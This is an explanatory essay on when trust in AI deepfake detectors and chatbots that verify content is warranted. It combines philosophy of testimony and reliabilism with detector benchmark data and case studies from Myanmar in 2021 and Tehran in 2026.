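# Relying on AI to verify what is real: when trust is warranted

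## What makes trust in a source warranted

AI verification means using AI to judge whether a photograph, video, text or claim is genuine. Two kinds of system do most of it. A detector classifies content as AI-made or not, usually by giving a score. An assistant is a general chatbot, such as Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok or OpenAI's ChatGPT, that people can question in ordinary words. Users mostly cannot check either system's answer by looking harder at the picture, so believing it means relying on a source. Philosophers have long argued about when that is reasonable. Their examples are witnesses, thermometers and doctors, and most of the argument predates AI, but their distinctions also apply to AI's answers.

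### Recordings as a check on witnesses

Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from what other people say. Listeners can reasonably accept it in part because speakers risk their reputations if they lie or talk about things they do not understand. For more than a century, people who doubted a witness could also hope for a recording. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings support and strengthen this trust in what others say, a role she calls an "epistemic backstop" ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge).

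Recordings sometimes correct false or conflicting testimony directly. In 1974 Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial in public. Then he handed over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and within weeks he resigned. Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination gave investigators a record to compare with the accounts of many eyewitnesses, who disagreed about where the shots had come from. Rini calls this acute correction. She thinks a less obvious effect, passive regulation, is more important. People who know that a camera may have been running have a reason to be accurate, whether or not they care much about honesty.

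Deepfakes, recordings that machine learning fabricates of people doing or saying what they never did, weaken both effects. Rini fears that a politician will be able to dismiss a damaging tape as a deepfake, and that after enough such episodes no tape will settle anything. This worries her more than viewers believing the fakes. She illustrates the loss with Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of a temple at Agrigento. She had been there, and the painting looked wrong to her, but she could not say why until she found a photograph, which showed that Klenze had rearranged the scene to please the eye. The photograph could correct the painting because its content did not depend on an artist's choices in the same way. If fakes become common, she argues, recordings will be like paintings, "only as reliable as the reputation of their creator".

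Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that recordings never warranted trust by themselves. Someone who believes a video relies on a whole practice of filming, editing and publishing, with its norms and sanctions. He borrows from the philosopher Dominic Lopes the point that news photographs remained credible in the age of Photoshop because the profession punishes manipulation, not because manipulation is difficult. The historical record supports him. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert sold photographs of the Communards' atrocities that he had assembled from street views, posed actors and substituted heads. Film-makers used toy boats to show the naval battles of the Spanish-American War, and newspapers routinely touched up their pictures. Standards improved when journalists began to use "fake", once a neutral word for a technique,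 as an insult, and news photographers built a professional identity around not faking pictures. On this account, deepfakes make a practice that was always imperfect somewhat worse.

The reply works best against the idea that fakery is new, but it helps less with the material people now most want to check. Professional norms bind people who could lose their reputation or job, but not someone who posts a clip from an anonymous account. Habgood-Coote was also reassured by how clumsy the deepfakes of 2022 were, but video generators now make convincing clips from a typed sentence. Both positions still support roughly the same conclusion, that a recording deserves belief to the extent that the viewer can connect it to someone who would answer for it. Viewers who can't make that connection need some other check, and a growing number of people ask an AI.

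### How many people check with AI

The best international figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026), for which the polling company YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% of respondents use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Of those users, 33% ask it to assess how reliable a news source is, which comes to about 3% of all respondents. This estimate is rough, because the institute asked the second question in 45 markets rather than 48, and a person who asks Grok about one suspicious video may not think of this as getting news. Judging a news source is also a different task from judging a photograph. Still, only a small minority use chatbots to check news sources, and this use ranks higher among the uses of chatbots in places where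 press freedom is low, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, or where trust in news is low, such as Hungary and Romania.

Among chatbot users, 44% trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of everyone. The Reuters Institute takes this partly as a sign that users think the tools perform reasonably well. People who already trusted chatbots may equally have been the ones who started using them, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. In 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to the original source. If people describe their own habits correctly, fewer than half of users regularly look at the original source.

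*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026, Pew Research Center) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. Among those who ever do, 57% say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes, which covers only the errors they noticed.

### A speaker, an instrument, an expert

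A traveller asks a stranger which platform the train leaves from, and goes there. A parent reads 39 degrees on a thermometer and keeps the child at home. A patient believes a cardiologist who explains that an irregular heartbeat is harmless. All three rely on a source, but the sources can fail in different ways, and different things would make relying on them reasonable.

The stranger offers testimony, which means telling someone that something is so as a reason to believe it. Strangers can lie, and the traveller who misses the train can blame this one, but nobody can blame a thermometer. Habgood-Coote adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's account of instruments, in which the parent who relies on the thermometer is relying on the people who designed, made and maintained it. The parent's belief is justified if those people kept to the proper standards and unjustified if they did not, even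 when the reading happens to be correct. The cardiologist is also a speaker, but the patient could not assess the cardiologist's reasons even after hearing them.

An AI verifier resembles both an instrument and a person giving testimony. A detector's score looks like an instrument reading. An assistant replies in sentences, often with a specialist's confidence, though philosophers dispute whether a chatbot can testify at all. It would be rash to assume in advance that only one comparison applies, so it helps to know what warranted trust requires in each case.

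Philosophers have long disagreed about whether listeners need positive grounds for believing a speaker or may believe them unless there is reason for doubt. Hardly anyone doubts that people learn from what others tell them. David Hume, as Gelfert (2018) recalls in *Testimony*, thought there was "no species of reasoning more common, more useful". But Hume held that a listener's right to believe must come from experience that similar reports by similar speakers usually match the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this view reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. Elizabeth Fricker, its best-known recent defender, holds a moderate version. In her view, listeners need not investigate every speaker's past, but they should watch for signs that the speaker is insincere or out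 of their depth, and have grounds for thinking the speaker is neither. She is worried about gullibility. Fricker (2014), writing about religious belief, observes that people can absorb the prevailing views of their community without consciously scrutinizing them.

The opposing camp allows trust by default. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that a child who waited for proof would never learn anything. C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that Hume's test is circular, because Hume says that "we" have found testimony to match the facts, yet almost all of that experience reached each of us through other people's reports. Tyler Burge gave the default its best-known formula, the Acceptance Principle. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2018) states the principle as an entitlement to accept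 an intelligible proposition that someone presents as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to". Burge thought he could establish this without appeal to experience, because an intelligible message comes, on the face of it, from a rational source, and reason is a guide to truth. Graham raises three doubts about that argument. One difficulty is that a perfectly rational speaker may have an excellent reason to lie.

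Default trust is subject to defeaters, the philosophers' term for information that removes or weakens a reason for trusting a source. A defeater may count against the claim itself (the departures board shows another platform) or against the speaker (the stranger turns out to be a tourist who arrived an hour ago). Because of defeaters, the two camps disagree less about AI verifiers than about human speakers. More than half of the Americans who get news from chatbots say they run into inaccuracies there at least sometimes. Even on Reid's side of the argument, these people have at least a partial defeater and so need a positive reason to believe the next answer. The camps still disagree about the newcomer who has never seen the system make a mistake. In that case, defenders of default trust have to explain why a permission that rests on human honesty, or on the rationality of speakers, should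 extend to software.

Experts raise a harder problem, because the listener may be unable to weigh their reasons at all. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by listing things he believes without holding the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. He then describes a layperson, B, who has not done the inquiry behind a claim and could not do it. B cannot assess the evidence of the expert, A, and perhaps cannot even understand it. Hardwig argues that B can still rationally believe the claim if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons are about A and whether A has done the necessary work, not about the claim itself.

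Hardwig argues that a belief can be rational even if the believer doesn't hold the evidence for it. The more a society knows, the smaller the share of it that any one member can check. If rational belief required holding the evidence oneself, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which Hardwig considers absurd. He also argues that a person who followed Kant's advice and tried to think for themselves about everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than one who deferred to experts. People can check on an expert by asking other experts, but this only lengthens the chain, since B then trusts C's word that A is sound. Hardwig insists that the chain must end with someone who has the evidence.

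Hardwig has had less success in arguing that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim at all. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, a reply to Hardwig, argues that a good reason to trust an expert is itself evidence for what the expert says. That seems right wherever someone has measured a source's record. If a doctor's diagnoses of a certain condition have proved correct nine times in ten, the next such diagnosis should make anyone more confident that the condition is present. Hardwig anticipated the objection and noted that most of his argument survives it, since B's reasons would still depend on A's.

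The condition about where the chain ends is the useful part for AI. A user of a detector need not understand its inner workings any more than a patient needs to understand cardiology. But somebody must have done the inquiry. For a detector, that would be whoever ran it on a large set of items, real and fake, whose origin they knew, and counted the mistakes. For an assistant that declares a video genuine, it is often unclear what the corresponding inquiry was, or whether there was one. (How a layperson should choose between experts who disagree is a separate problem, which Hardwig set aside.)

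### Reliability and reasons

These disputes are part of a more general one about what justifies a belief. Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, proposed in 1979, holds that a belief is justified, roughly, if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight but not wishful thinking. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable, or even to have thought about it. The view therefore allows small children and animals, who learn about the world without theories of perception, to have justified beliefs. It also ties justification directly to getting things right.

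On the rival view, a belief is justified only if the believer can find, on reflection, a reason to hold it. Laurence BonJour argued for this in 1980 with an imaginary clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's power is completely reliable within a certain range, but he has no evidence that he has it, or that anyone could. It leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Norman's belief meets Goldman's simplest standard, but it seems irrational to BonJour and to many later readers because, from Norman's own point of view, it is no better than a hunch.

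Phones have made cases like Norman's ordinary. Suppose a woman picks a detection app because she likes the icon, and by luck it is excellent. Her beliefs about which pictures are fake now come from a reliable process, but she has no reason to think so. Now suppose a man carefully reads an app's test results, which the company invented. He has what seem to him good reasons to trust the app, but his beliefs come from an unreliable process. Reliabilists would favour the woman's claim to warrant, while those who require accessible reasons would favour the man's. A sensible person would not want to be in either position before forwarding a video to a newspaper.

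Reliabilism also faces the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998. The process that produces a belief can be described in many ways. The woman's belief comes from consulting an app, from consulting this app, and from consulting this app about a dark, compressed video of a street at night. These processes may have quite different success rates, and philosophers disagree about whether theory can pick out the right description. In practice, the narrower description is nearly always more informative, because users want to know about the particular item they are checking.

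### Warranted trust and blind trust

As a working definition, trust in a source is warranted when the source is reliable for the question at hand under the current conditions, and the person relying on it has a good reason to do so and confidence that matches its reliability. Blind trust would continue unchanged if the source became unreliable.

A source can give the right answer without deserving trust. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock, not knowing it has stopped, at the very moment when its hands show the correct time, say ten past three. His belief is true, and he has a decent reason for it, since public clocks mostly work. But if he had looked at the clock at four, he would have believed just as firmly that it was ten past three, because the clock's answer did not depend on the time. Similarly, a program that labelled every photograph "real" would be correct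 about every genuine photograph but useless for telling genuine ones from fakes. We cannot distinguish such a program from a good one by a single correct verdict, or by a run of them on similar material.

The clock fails the definition's reliability requirement, while Norman and the woman with the lucky app fail its requirement of a good reason. That second requirement is meant to be modest, in Hardwig's spirit. Knowing that competent outsiders have tested the tool on similar material can be enough, but the tool's own assurance that it is trustworthy is not, because relying on it would be circular. The confidence requirement rules out misusing a source that has some value, for example by treating one that is right seven times in ten as if it were never wrong.

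Trust in a source is blind when a person would keep trusting it even if it stopped being reliable. Suppose two journalists use the same detector on the same clip and get the same correct result. One knows how it performed in tests on similar footage and occasionally runs it on clips she filmed herself. The other uses it because it came up first in a search. If an update made the detector unreliable without any obvious sign, she would probably find out within a few weeks. He would keep using it as before, and today's result would not show this difference between them.

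The definitions of warranted trust and blind trust are not exact opposites. The man under the stopped clock lacks warranted trust, but he need not be trusting blindly, since he may well look again, see that the hands have not moved and stop relying on the clock. Conversely, a user may have read a sound evaluation of a detector a year ago and not looked for news of it since. His trust seems to be warranted for as long as the detector stays good, but he would go on trusting it if it went bad. The evaluation probably gradually stops being a good reason to rely on the detector, because fakes change as generators improve. How quickly this happens depends on the tool and the fakes.

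"Reliable" in the definition has to be quantified, and a single accuracy figure is not enough. Four terms cover most of what a user needs to know.

- The detection rate is the share of fakes that a detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of fakes among the items that someone is checking.
- Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right, so that a well-calibrated source is correct on about 80% of the answers to which it attaches 80% confidence.

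A detector's detection rate and false positive rate mean little without each other, since a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate and a false positive rate of 100%. Both rates describe how the tool performed on particular test material. A tool's validated range is the kinds of content and the conditions for which testing has shown it to be reliable. A detector that catches nearly every fake in a collection of sharp studio portraits may miss many of the same fakes once a messaging app has compressed them, so a user who knows only the figure for the portraits has no good reason yet to believe its verdict on a compressed copy.

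## Real footage declared fake: Myanmar in 2021 and Tehran in 2026

On 1 February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. In March, military-run television showed a confession by Phyo Min Thein, the former chief minister of Yangon, whom the army was holding prisoner. He said he had gone alone to Aung San Suu Kyi's house three or four times with silk, food, US dollars and gold bars, hoping to win her support for his work in the region. Her lawyers denied that she was corrupt.

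Many viewers decided that the video was a deepfake because the minister's lips seemed out of sync with the sound and the voice seemed wrong. KrASIA's *Did Myanmar's military deepfake a minister's corruption confession?* quotes the historian Thant Myint U, who had met the minister dozens of times and agreed that it did not sound like him. Some viewers then ran the clip through Deepware, a public deepfake-detection website. It gave a 90% chance that an algorithm had generated the minister's appearance, and people shared the result widely.

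Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, told KrASIA that nobody could judge a video of such public importance on a detector's score alone, especially when the copies were compressed and low in resolution. Compression could explain the odd lip movements, and a frightened man reading from a teleprompter in a bare room would not sound as he did in television interviews. The next day, in Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?*, Gregory said that someone was probably putting words in the minister's mouth, but "it is unlikely they are being placed there digitally".

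He did not claim to have proved this, and he acknowledged that the broadcaster might have deliberately degraded the picture to hide a forgery. Later accounts are more certain. MediaCommons' *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset* states that the video was a forced confession and that the online tools were wrong. However, much of the published expert opinion comes from WITNESS, so these accounts are not several independent findings. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the video is probably genuine footage of a coerced man.

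The viewers were therefore right to distrust the confession, but probably wrong about why. A real video can show someone reading out a false statement under threat. Even a perfect deepfake detector could not have shown whether Phyo Min Thein was telling the truth.

### What "90%" could mean

A typical detector is a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the number up for fakes and down for genuine items, but does not guarantee that it matches the probability that an item is fake. Deepware's figure may therefore mean neither that nine in ten videos with this score are fakes nor that the site gets nine in ten videos right, though a viewer could read it either way.

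Developers can turn a detector's raw score into a probability by calibrating it. The goal, as stated in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026), is that 90% of the items that score 0.9 should be fakes. A developer runs the detector on items of known origin that were not used to train it, records the raw scores, and fits a curve from each score to the share of fakes found at that score. The curve may be S-shaped (Platt scaling) or a staircase that only rises (isotonic regression). If 80% of the items with raw scores near 0.97 are fakes, the calibrated tool reports 0.8 for them.

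The usual measure of what is still wrong is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the items by score, divides them into groups, and compares the average score in each group with the share of fakes in it:

ECE = Σ (items in group ÷ all items) × |average score in group − share of fakes in group|

An error of 0.03 means the stated probabilities are off by about three percentage points on average. A low error alone does not make a detector useful. If 83% of the items in a collection are fakes, a program that outputs 0.83 for every item is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the fakes from the real items.

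Researchers mostly use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a detector tells fakes from genuine items. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

A calibration curve describes the material it was fitted on and can fail on other material. Biswas measured how badly, testing three published detectors trained on face swaps against fakes from about twenty generators (programs that make fakes). The raw scores were off by 0.02 where a detector separated fakes from genuine frames well, and by as much as 0.58 where it separated them worst. Biswas then fitted one curve for one of the detectors, using six familiar face-swap generators, and applied it unchanged to all the other generators, as a company with a deployed product would have to. Where the detector's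 AUC, a measure of how well it separates fakes from genuine frames, was above 85%, the average error was 0.033. Where the AUC was below 60%, the stated probabilities were off by an average of 0.451, and nothing in the tool's output indicated the error.

About a hundred labelled frames from the unfamiliar generator were usually enough to correct the calibration, but someone checking a single suspicious video does not have labelled frames from the same source.

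Biswas varied the generator but not the compression, so these figures don't apply directly to the Myanmar broadcast. The cause of the failure is general, however, because a calibration curve fitted to one kind of material is a poor guide to another. To read Deepware's 90% as a probability, a viewer needed to know that the site had been calibrated on low-resolution television footage that had been copied and re-uploaded. According to WITNESS, the amateurs who ran the test did not know how or when detection tools work, and had no expert to ask.

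### From the benchmark to the field

Developers usually compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of real and fake items, and many detectors score above 90% on them. Deepfake-Eval-2024 was an early attempt to test detectors outside these benchmarks, using images, audio and video that people had circulated online during 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC in this test and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, puts the AUC loss at 45–50% for some types of media, which would reduce a detector that had scored close to 100% to about chance.

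Newer tests have had more mixed results. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos of political content that had spread on social media since 2018 and whose origin journalists or fact-checkers had established. Most were low-resolution. The best academic detectors reached an AUC of about 75% on images and 74% on videos. Several commercial tools did much better on images, and Reality Defender classified 93.5% of the images correctly. On video, all three commercial tools tested were less accurate than calling every video fake, which would have been right 81.5% of the time because 141 of the 173 videos were fake.

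*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 fake and 21 genuine. Most were tiny, at most 256 pixels on the longer side. Because this was a stress test, its error rates will overstate those on ordinary pictures. The table converts the published rates from both studies into counts.

| Tool | Material | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake | Source |
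|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | Political images | 188 of 199 | 4 of 32 | Lin and colleagues |
| AI or Not | Political images | 176 of 200 | 1 of 32 | Lin and colleagues |
| AI or Not | Political videos | 117 of 141 | 19 of 32 | Lin and colleagues |
| Hive | Political images | 163 of 200 | 1 of 32 | Lin and colleagues |
| Hive | Political videos | 48 of 141 | 3 of 32 | Lin and colleagues |
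| Reality Defender | Difficult images | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 | Deshmukh and colleagues |
| Hive | Difficult images | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 | Deshmukh and colleagues |
| dima806 (open-source) | Difficult images | 79 of 79 | 19 of 21 | Deshmukh and colleagues |

In a case like Myanmar, the false-alarm column matters most. AI or Not wrongly flagged one genuine political image in 32 as fake, but 19 genuine videos in 32. With so few videos, the true rate for video could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Someone who had learned to trust the tool on photographs would have had no warning that it was so much worse on video. Hive seldom flagged genuine videos but missed about two thirds of the fake ones. One sentence in the paper describes the opposite pattern for Hive, but the published rates fit only this reading.

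Some tools rank items well but still mislead users because their scores are too high or too low. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, the commercial detector TruthScan had an AUC of 92%, meaning that a randomly chosen fake would score above a randomly chosen genuine image about 92% of the time. But with the cut-off at 50, it caught only 28 of 79 fakes. A user who sees "40% likely to be AI" would probably feel reassured, even though a 40 from this tool on these images might be a strong warning. An expert with labelled examples could move the cut-off, but Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary users rarely have such examples and that the right cut-off changes as new kinds of fakes appear.

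In a recent test, detectors' performance fell most on fakes from new video generators. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) paired 271 genuine clips of people speaking in public with 2,420 matching fakes, made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. It tested nine detectors trained on a collection of face manipulations from 2019. A detector that scored an AUC of 94% on an older style of fake scored 50% on these, and the best of the nine reached 70%. The clips were clean five-second files, so compression did not cause the drop.

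People did not do much better. In the DF26 study, an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted clips and correctly identified 52.6% of the new fakes and 76% of the genuine clips. By contrast, *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports that human judges reached an AUC of 93% and beat every automated method. The choice of fakes probably explains much of the gap, because the DF26 volunteers identified 70–75% of the fakes from two other collections in the same sitting.

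### What the averages leave out

Benchmarks contain the material that researchers can get, which is often clean, in a major language and easy to label. WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes disputed recordings from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic specialists. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, presents a framework for judging whether detectors work for those who most need them. It draws on the Force's cases between March 2023 and April 2025 and on interviews with the people involved, and it lists Phyo Min Thein's confession among the genuine recordings that public detectors have wrongly flagged as fake.

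Compression is one of the biggest difficulties they describe. Social media platforms and messaging apps re-encode uploads, usually at lower quality, and each further share can alter the file again. This can erase the faint traces that detectors look for. The specialists declined some cases because the copies were too poor, and the tools failed for the same reason on a video that purported to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine. Cropping an AI-made image or lowering its resolution made one public detector change its verdict from fake to authentic. By contrast, Lin and colleagues found that blurring or compressing their political material further usually made little difference. They attribute this to the damage social media had already done.

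Language is another obstacle, above all for audio. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a leaked recording in which a former Cambodian prime minister seemed to order a killing. Some tools could not process it because they did not support Khmer. In Sudan, specialists assessed a walkie-talkie transmission, a kind of sound missing from the detectors' training data, and reported low confidence. These individual cases show that audio detectors can fail in these ways, but not how often.

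Access to detection tools is also unequal. anlen and Wojciak mention subscription fees, tools that require programming skills, and services that raise their prices once journalists depend on them. In Mexico, journalists ran an original photograph and a manipulated version of it through several public detectors and got contradictory results, including a false finding that the original was manipulated. Specialists with better tools settled the question. A newsroom that can't reach such specialists has only the contradictory results, and fact-checkers told the researchers that they often did not know how to interpret a confidence score. WITNESS had concluded after Myanmar that open tools without support or context are "more dangerous than useful". That seems too strong for a newsroom that knows a tool's limits, but it fits a website that gives an anxious public only a percentage.

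### Could the score have given anyone knowledge?

The philosopher Ernest Sosa has proposed, roughly, that an instrument's reading can give knowledge only if the claim belongs to a field the instrument covers, and the instrument is built and placed so that it would not easily give a false reading in that field. A car's fuel gauge can meet this condition on a level road and fail it on a steep hill, even though the gauge is the same.

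The phrase "not easily" comes from a more general requirement that philosophers call safety. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) explains it with an example that Alvin Goldman made famous. Barnaby, on a train, admires a barn. It is a real barn, but the local council has filled the area with painted façades that look the same from the train. Barnaby's belief is true, yet he could very easily have been looking at a façade and believed the same thing. Most philosophers conclude that he does not know he is looking at a barn, because he is right only by luck. (Studies have found that people without philosophical training are more willing to say he knows.)

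The Myanmar viewers who believed the score probably had a false belief, which cannot be knowledge. But even if the army really had forged the video, the 90% score would not have given them knowledge, because they would have been right only by luck. The army could easily have filmed a frightened prisoner reading a script instead, and that video could have reached Facebook in the same poor condition. Deepware would probably have given it a high score too, since the actual video was probably made that way. So the viewers would have believed the video was a deepfake however the army had made it.

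By Sosa's condition, the fault lay in using Deepware on a compressed broadcast, though it may have been a decent tool for clear videos of faces. Philosophers disagree about how similar another possibility must be to the actual case before it counts against a belief, a difficulty much like the generality problem for reliabilism. That disagreement hardly matters in Myanmar, because the leading alternative to a deepfake was, from the start, a genuine forced confession.

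A viewer could easily have tested Deepware on twenty genuine speeches from the same station, using the compressed copies that people had posted online. If Deepware also gave high scores to this undisputed footage, its 90% score for the minister's video was not evidence of a fake. If it gave all twenty low scores, the 90% deserved more attention, although stress, poor lighting and a bad connection would still have had to be ruled out as causes.

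### Harris's arguments against relying on detectors

Harris (2024) argues in *AI or Your Lying Eyes* that the trouble is more fundamental than poor testing, because detectors cannot solve the problem that deepfakes create and relying on them has drawbacks of its own.

He first argues that a detector can at best recognise fakes whose flaws resemble those in its training material, so one that works well today may be useless against next year's fakes. It may also do harm, because people may believe a sophisticated fake that passes the check. He cites experiments in which warning labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled false ones seem more accurate. Because genuine videos vastly outnumber deepfakes, he also worries that even a tiny rate of false alarms would discredit a great many real ones.

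The DF26 results support his point about the fall in performance. But Shykula and colleagues also retrained their best detector on a small set of clips from one recent generator. Its AUC then rose to 93% or more on three of the four commercial generators, none of which had supplied training clips. On the fourth it stayed at about 70%, and retraining on clips from a different recent generator made the detector slightly worse on average. So a detector stays reliable for a short and somewhat unpredictable time, which is a reason to ask when someone last tested it. The retraining results suggest that developers can partly catch up, so the argument doesn't justify ignoring detectors altogether.

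Harris also argues that most people cannot examine a detector, so they have to trust the companies behind it. Americans' trust in the technology industry has fallen since 2017, and he expects people to resist verdicts that contradict their own eyes or their politics while accepting those that suit them. In Myanmar, the public readily trusted a website that few people can have known anything about. Its result matched what they had heard and what they already believed about the army, with good reason. This supports Harris's point about convenient verdicts, but it also shows that people can trust a detector too easily. The same public might well have dismissed a low score as worthless, and people who accept only the results they like are not relying on the detector.

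Harris's most distinctive argument is about autonomy. He thinks people remain autonomous if they choose whom to rely on in a way that reflects their own values and inquiries. This ideal is looser than requiring them to work everything out for themselves, which he, like Hardwig, thinks would leave them with worse beliefs. A doctor who uses diagnostic software can meet it, because medical training increasingly covers what such software does and how reliable it is, but someone who sees a label on a video usually cannot. Video has also let ordinary people see distant events for themselves, and Harris fears that if a machine must verify every clip first, they may stop treating their own eyes as a source of knowledge.

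How much this matters depends on how well people can still spot fakes themselves. With one of the DF26 generators, which animates a real opening frame, the volunteers recognised only 25% of the fakes. They called genuine clips fake almost as often, so they were practically guessing. Three of the detectors reached an AUC of 80–84% on the same fakes, evidently by using traces that people cannot see. Viewers who judge such clips for themselves keep their independence but can barely tell real from fake. Harris accepts that a person who knows a detector's training and record can rely on it without giving up autonomy. That is close to the requirement that warranted trust rest on a good reason, and publishing field tests in a form that non-specialists can read would help meet it. Harris concludes that detectors have a role, for instance in prompting people to take a second look, but he puts more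 hope in finding sources and channels that deserve trust.

### Invented forensics in Tehran

Rini feared that politicians would dismiss damaging tapes as deepfakes. The advantage they gain is called the "liar's dividend", and others are left to prove that a genuine recording is real. anlen gives an example from Ghana, where a vice-presidential candidate disowned a video of himself making controversial promises. The video showed a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter, and footage existed from several angles. Specialists confirmed that it was authentic, though proving that a recording is unaltered is harder than finding an alteration. In Myanmar, people without power made the deepfake claim, and Gregory warned them that the army could use the same tactic against citizens' videos of its abuses.

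By 2026 people had begun to supply evidence for such claims. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes two cases from the US-Israeli war with Iran. On 1 March a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims for the Student News Network, an outlet with ties to the Iranian state, and newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph* published his pictures. Soon afterwards an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted copies covered in coloured "heatmaps", along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and declared the photographs "very likely all AI-generated images". The posts spread quickly.

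Genuine forensic heatmaps colour the parts of a picture where software has found irregularities, such as a painted-over patch. Two specialists who looked at the Tehran examples thought they were bogus. Nikos Sarris, of the media-verification group MeVer, noted that the colours did not mark any meaningful feature, and that detectors of AI-made images typically judge the picture as a whole. İlke Demir, who runs a company that works on the origins of content, believed that an AI had drawn the heatmaps. Their legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale.

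Kouchari responded by posting his originals next to the edited versions. Both showed the same three people in the same positions, but the originals had flat natural light and the edited versions were heavily processed. The editing may have made the published pictures look artificial, and AI enhancement filters can confuse detectors. He wrote that he did not expect even the raw files to persuade his accusers, and he later deleted the post.

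On 9 March 2026, *The New York Times* published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute declared the picture fabricated and posted an error level analysis, a real technique that saves a JPEG image again at a known quality and maps how much each region changes. Pasted-in material with a different compression history may stand out. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, and taking a screenshot adds compression effects, so the map could not show whether the original was authentic. The account also published a "normal map", a tool from 3D graphics that turns changes in brightness into coloured patterns and cannot detect AI images. Craig Silverman, the journalist who discovered the use of a screenshot, calls this kind of analysis "forensic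 cosplay". The thread drew more than 600,000 views on X. The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented how image compression normally behaves, but many Iranians abroad already believed the claim.

A lay reader could hardly have recognised either fault. Real forensic reports also contain brightly coloured maps with technical names that take a specialist to interpret. In the *New York Times* case, Instagram's interface was visible in the analysed picture, but only someone who knew how error level analysis works would see why that mattered. If nobody computed the heatmaps from Kouchari's photographs, they would have looked just as alarming whether or not the photographs were genuine, just as Russell's stopped clock shows the same time at any hour. Hardwig requires that a chain of reliance end with someone who has the evidence. Here the chain ran from a reader to a friend's post, to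 a stranger on X, to a coloured picture, and nobody along it had done the inquiry that the picture appeared to report.

A lay reader could check whether anyone else had photographed the scene. Hamid Vakili had photographed it seconds later, from another position and with other victims in the frame. If Kouchari's pictures were fake, two photographers would have to have produced matching fakes of the same place at the same moment. Such corroboration is much better evidence than a detector's score, and assessing it requires no knowledge of image compression.

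anlen and Alimardani call Vakili's pictures independent corroboration. They are independent of Kouchari's camera and editing, but not of his distributor, because both men's work reached the world through Parspix and the French agency Abaca Press. That same month, as Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, report, newsrooms discovered that Abaca had been passing on AI-made pictures of Iran from another supplier, SalamPix. *Der Spiegel* and Deutsche Welle had both published images from that supplier, and the largest Dutch agency removed about 1,000 photographs related to Iran from its database. Abaca's name was therefore a weak guarantee in March 2026, and publication in several newspapers added little to it, because editors generally take an agency's pictures on trust. The strength of Vakili's photographs lies in how closely they agree with Kouchari's about the place and the moment. Footage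 from a resident's phone or a satellite image of the damaged square would have added more, since neither would have come through Abaca.

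## AI-writing detectors and accused students

A university that suspects AI wrote an essay often has only the essay and the student's word to go on, whereas editors can compare a disputed photograph with other pictures of the same scene. Since 2023, many universities have turned to software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote.

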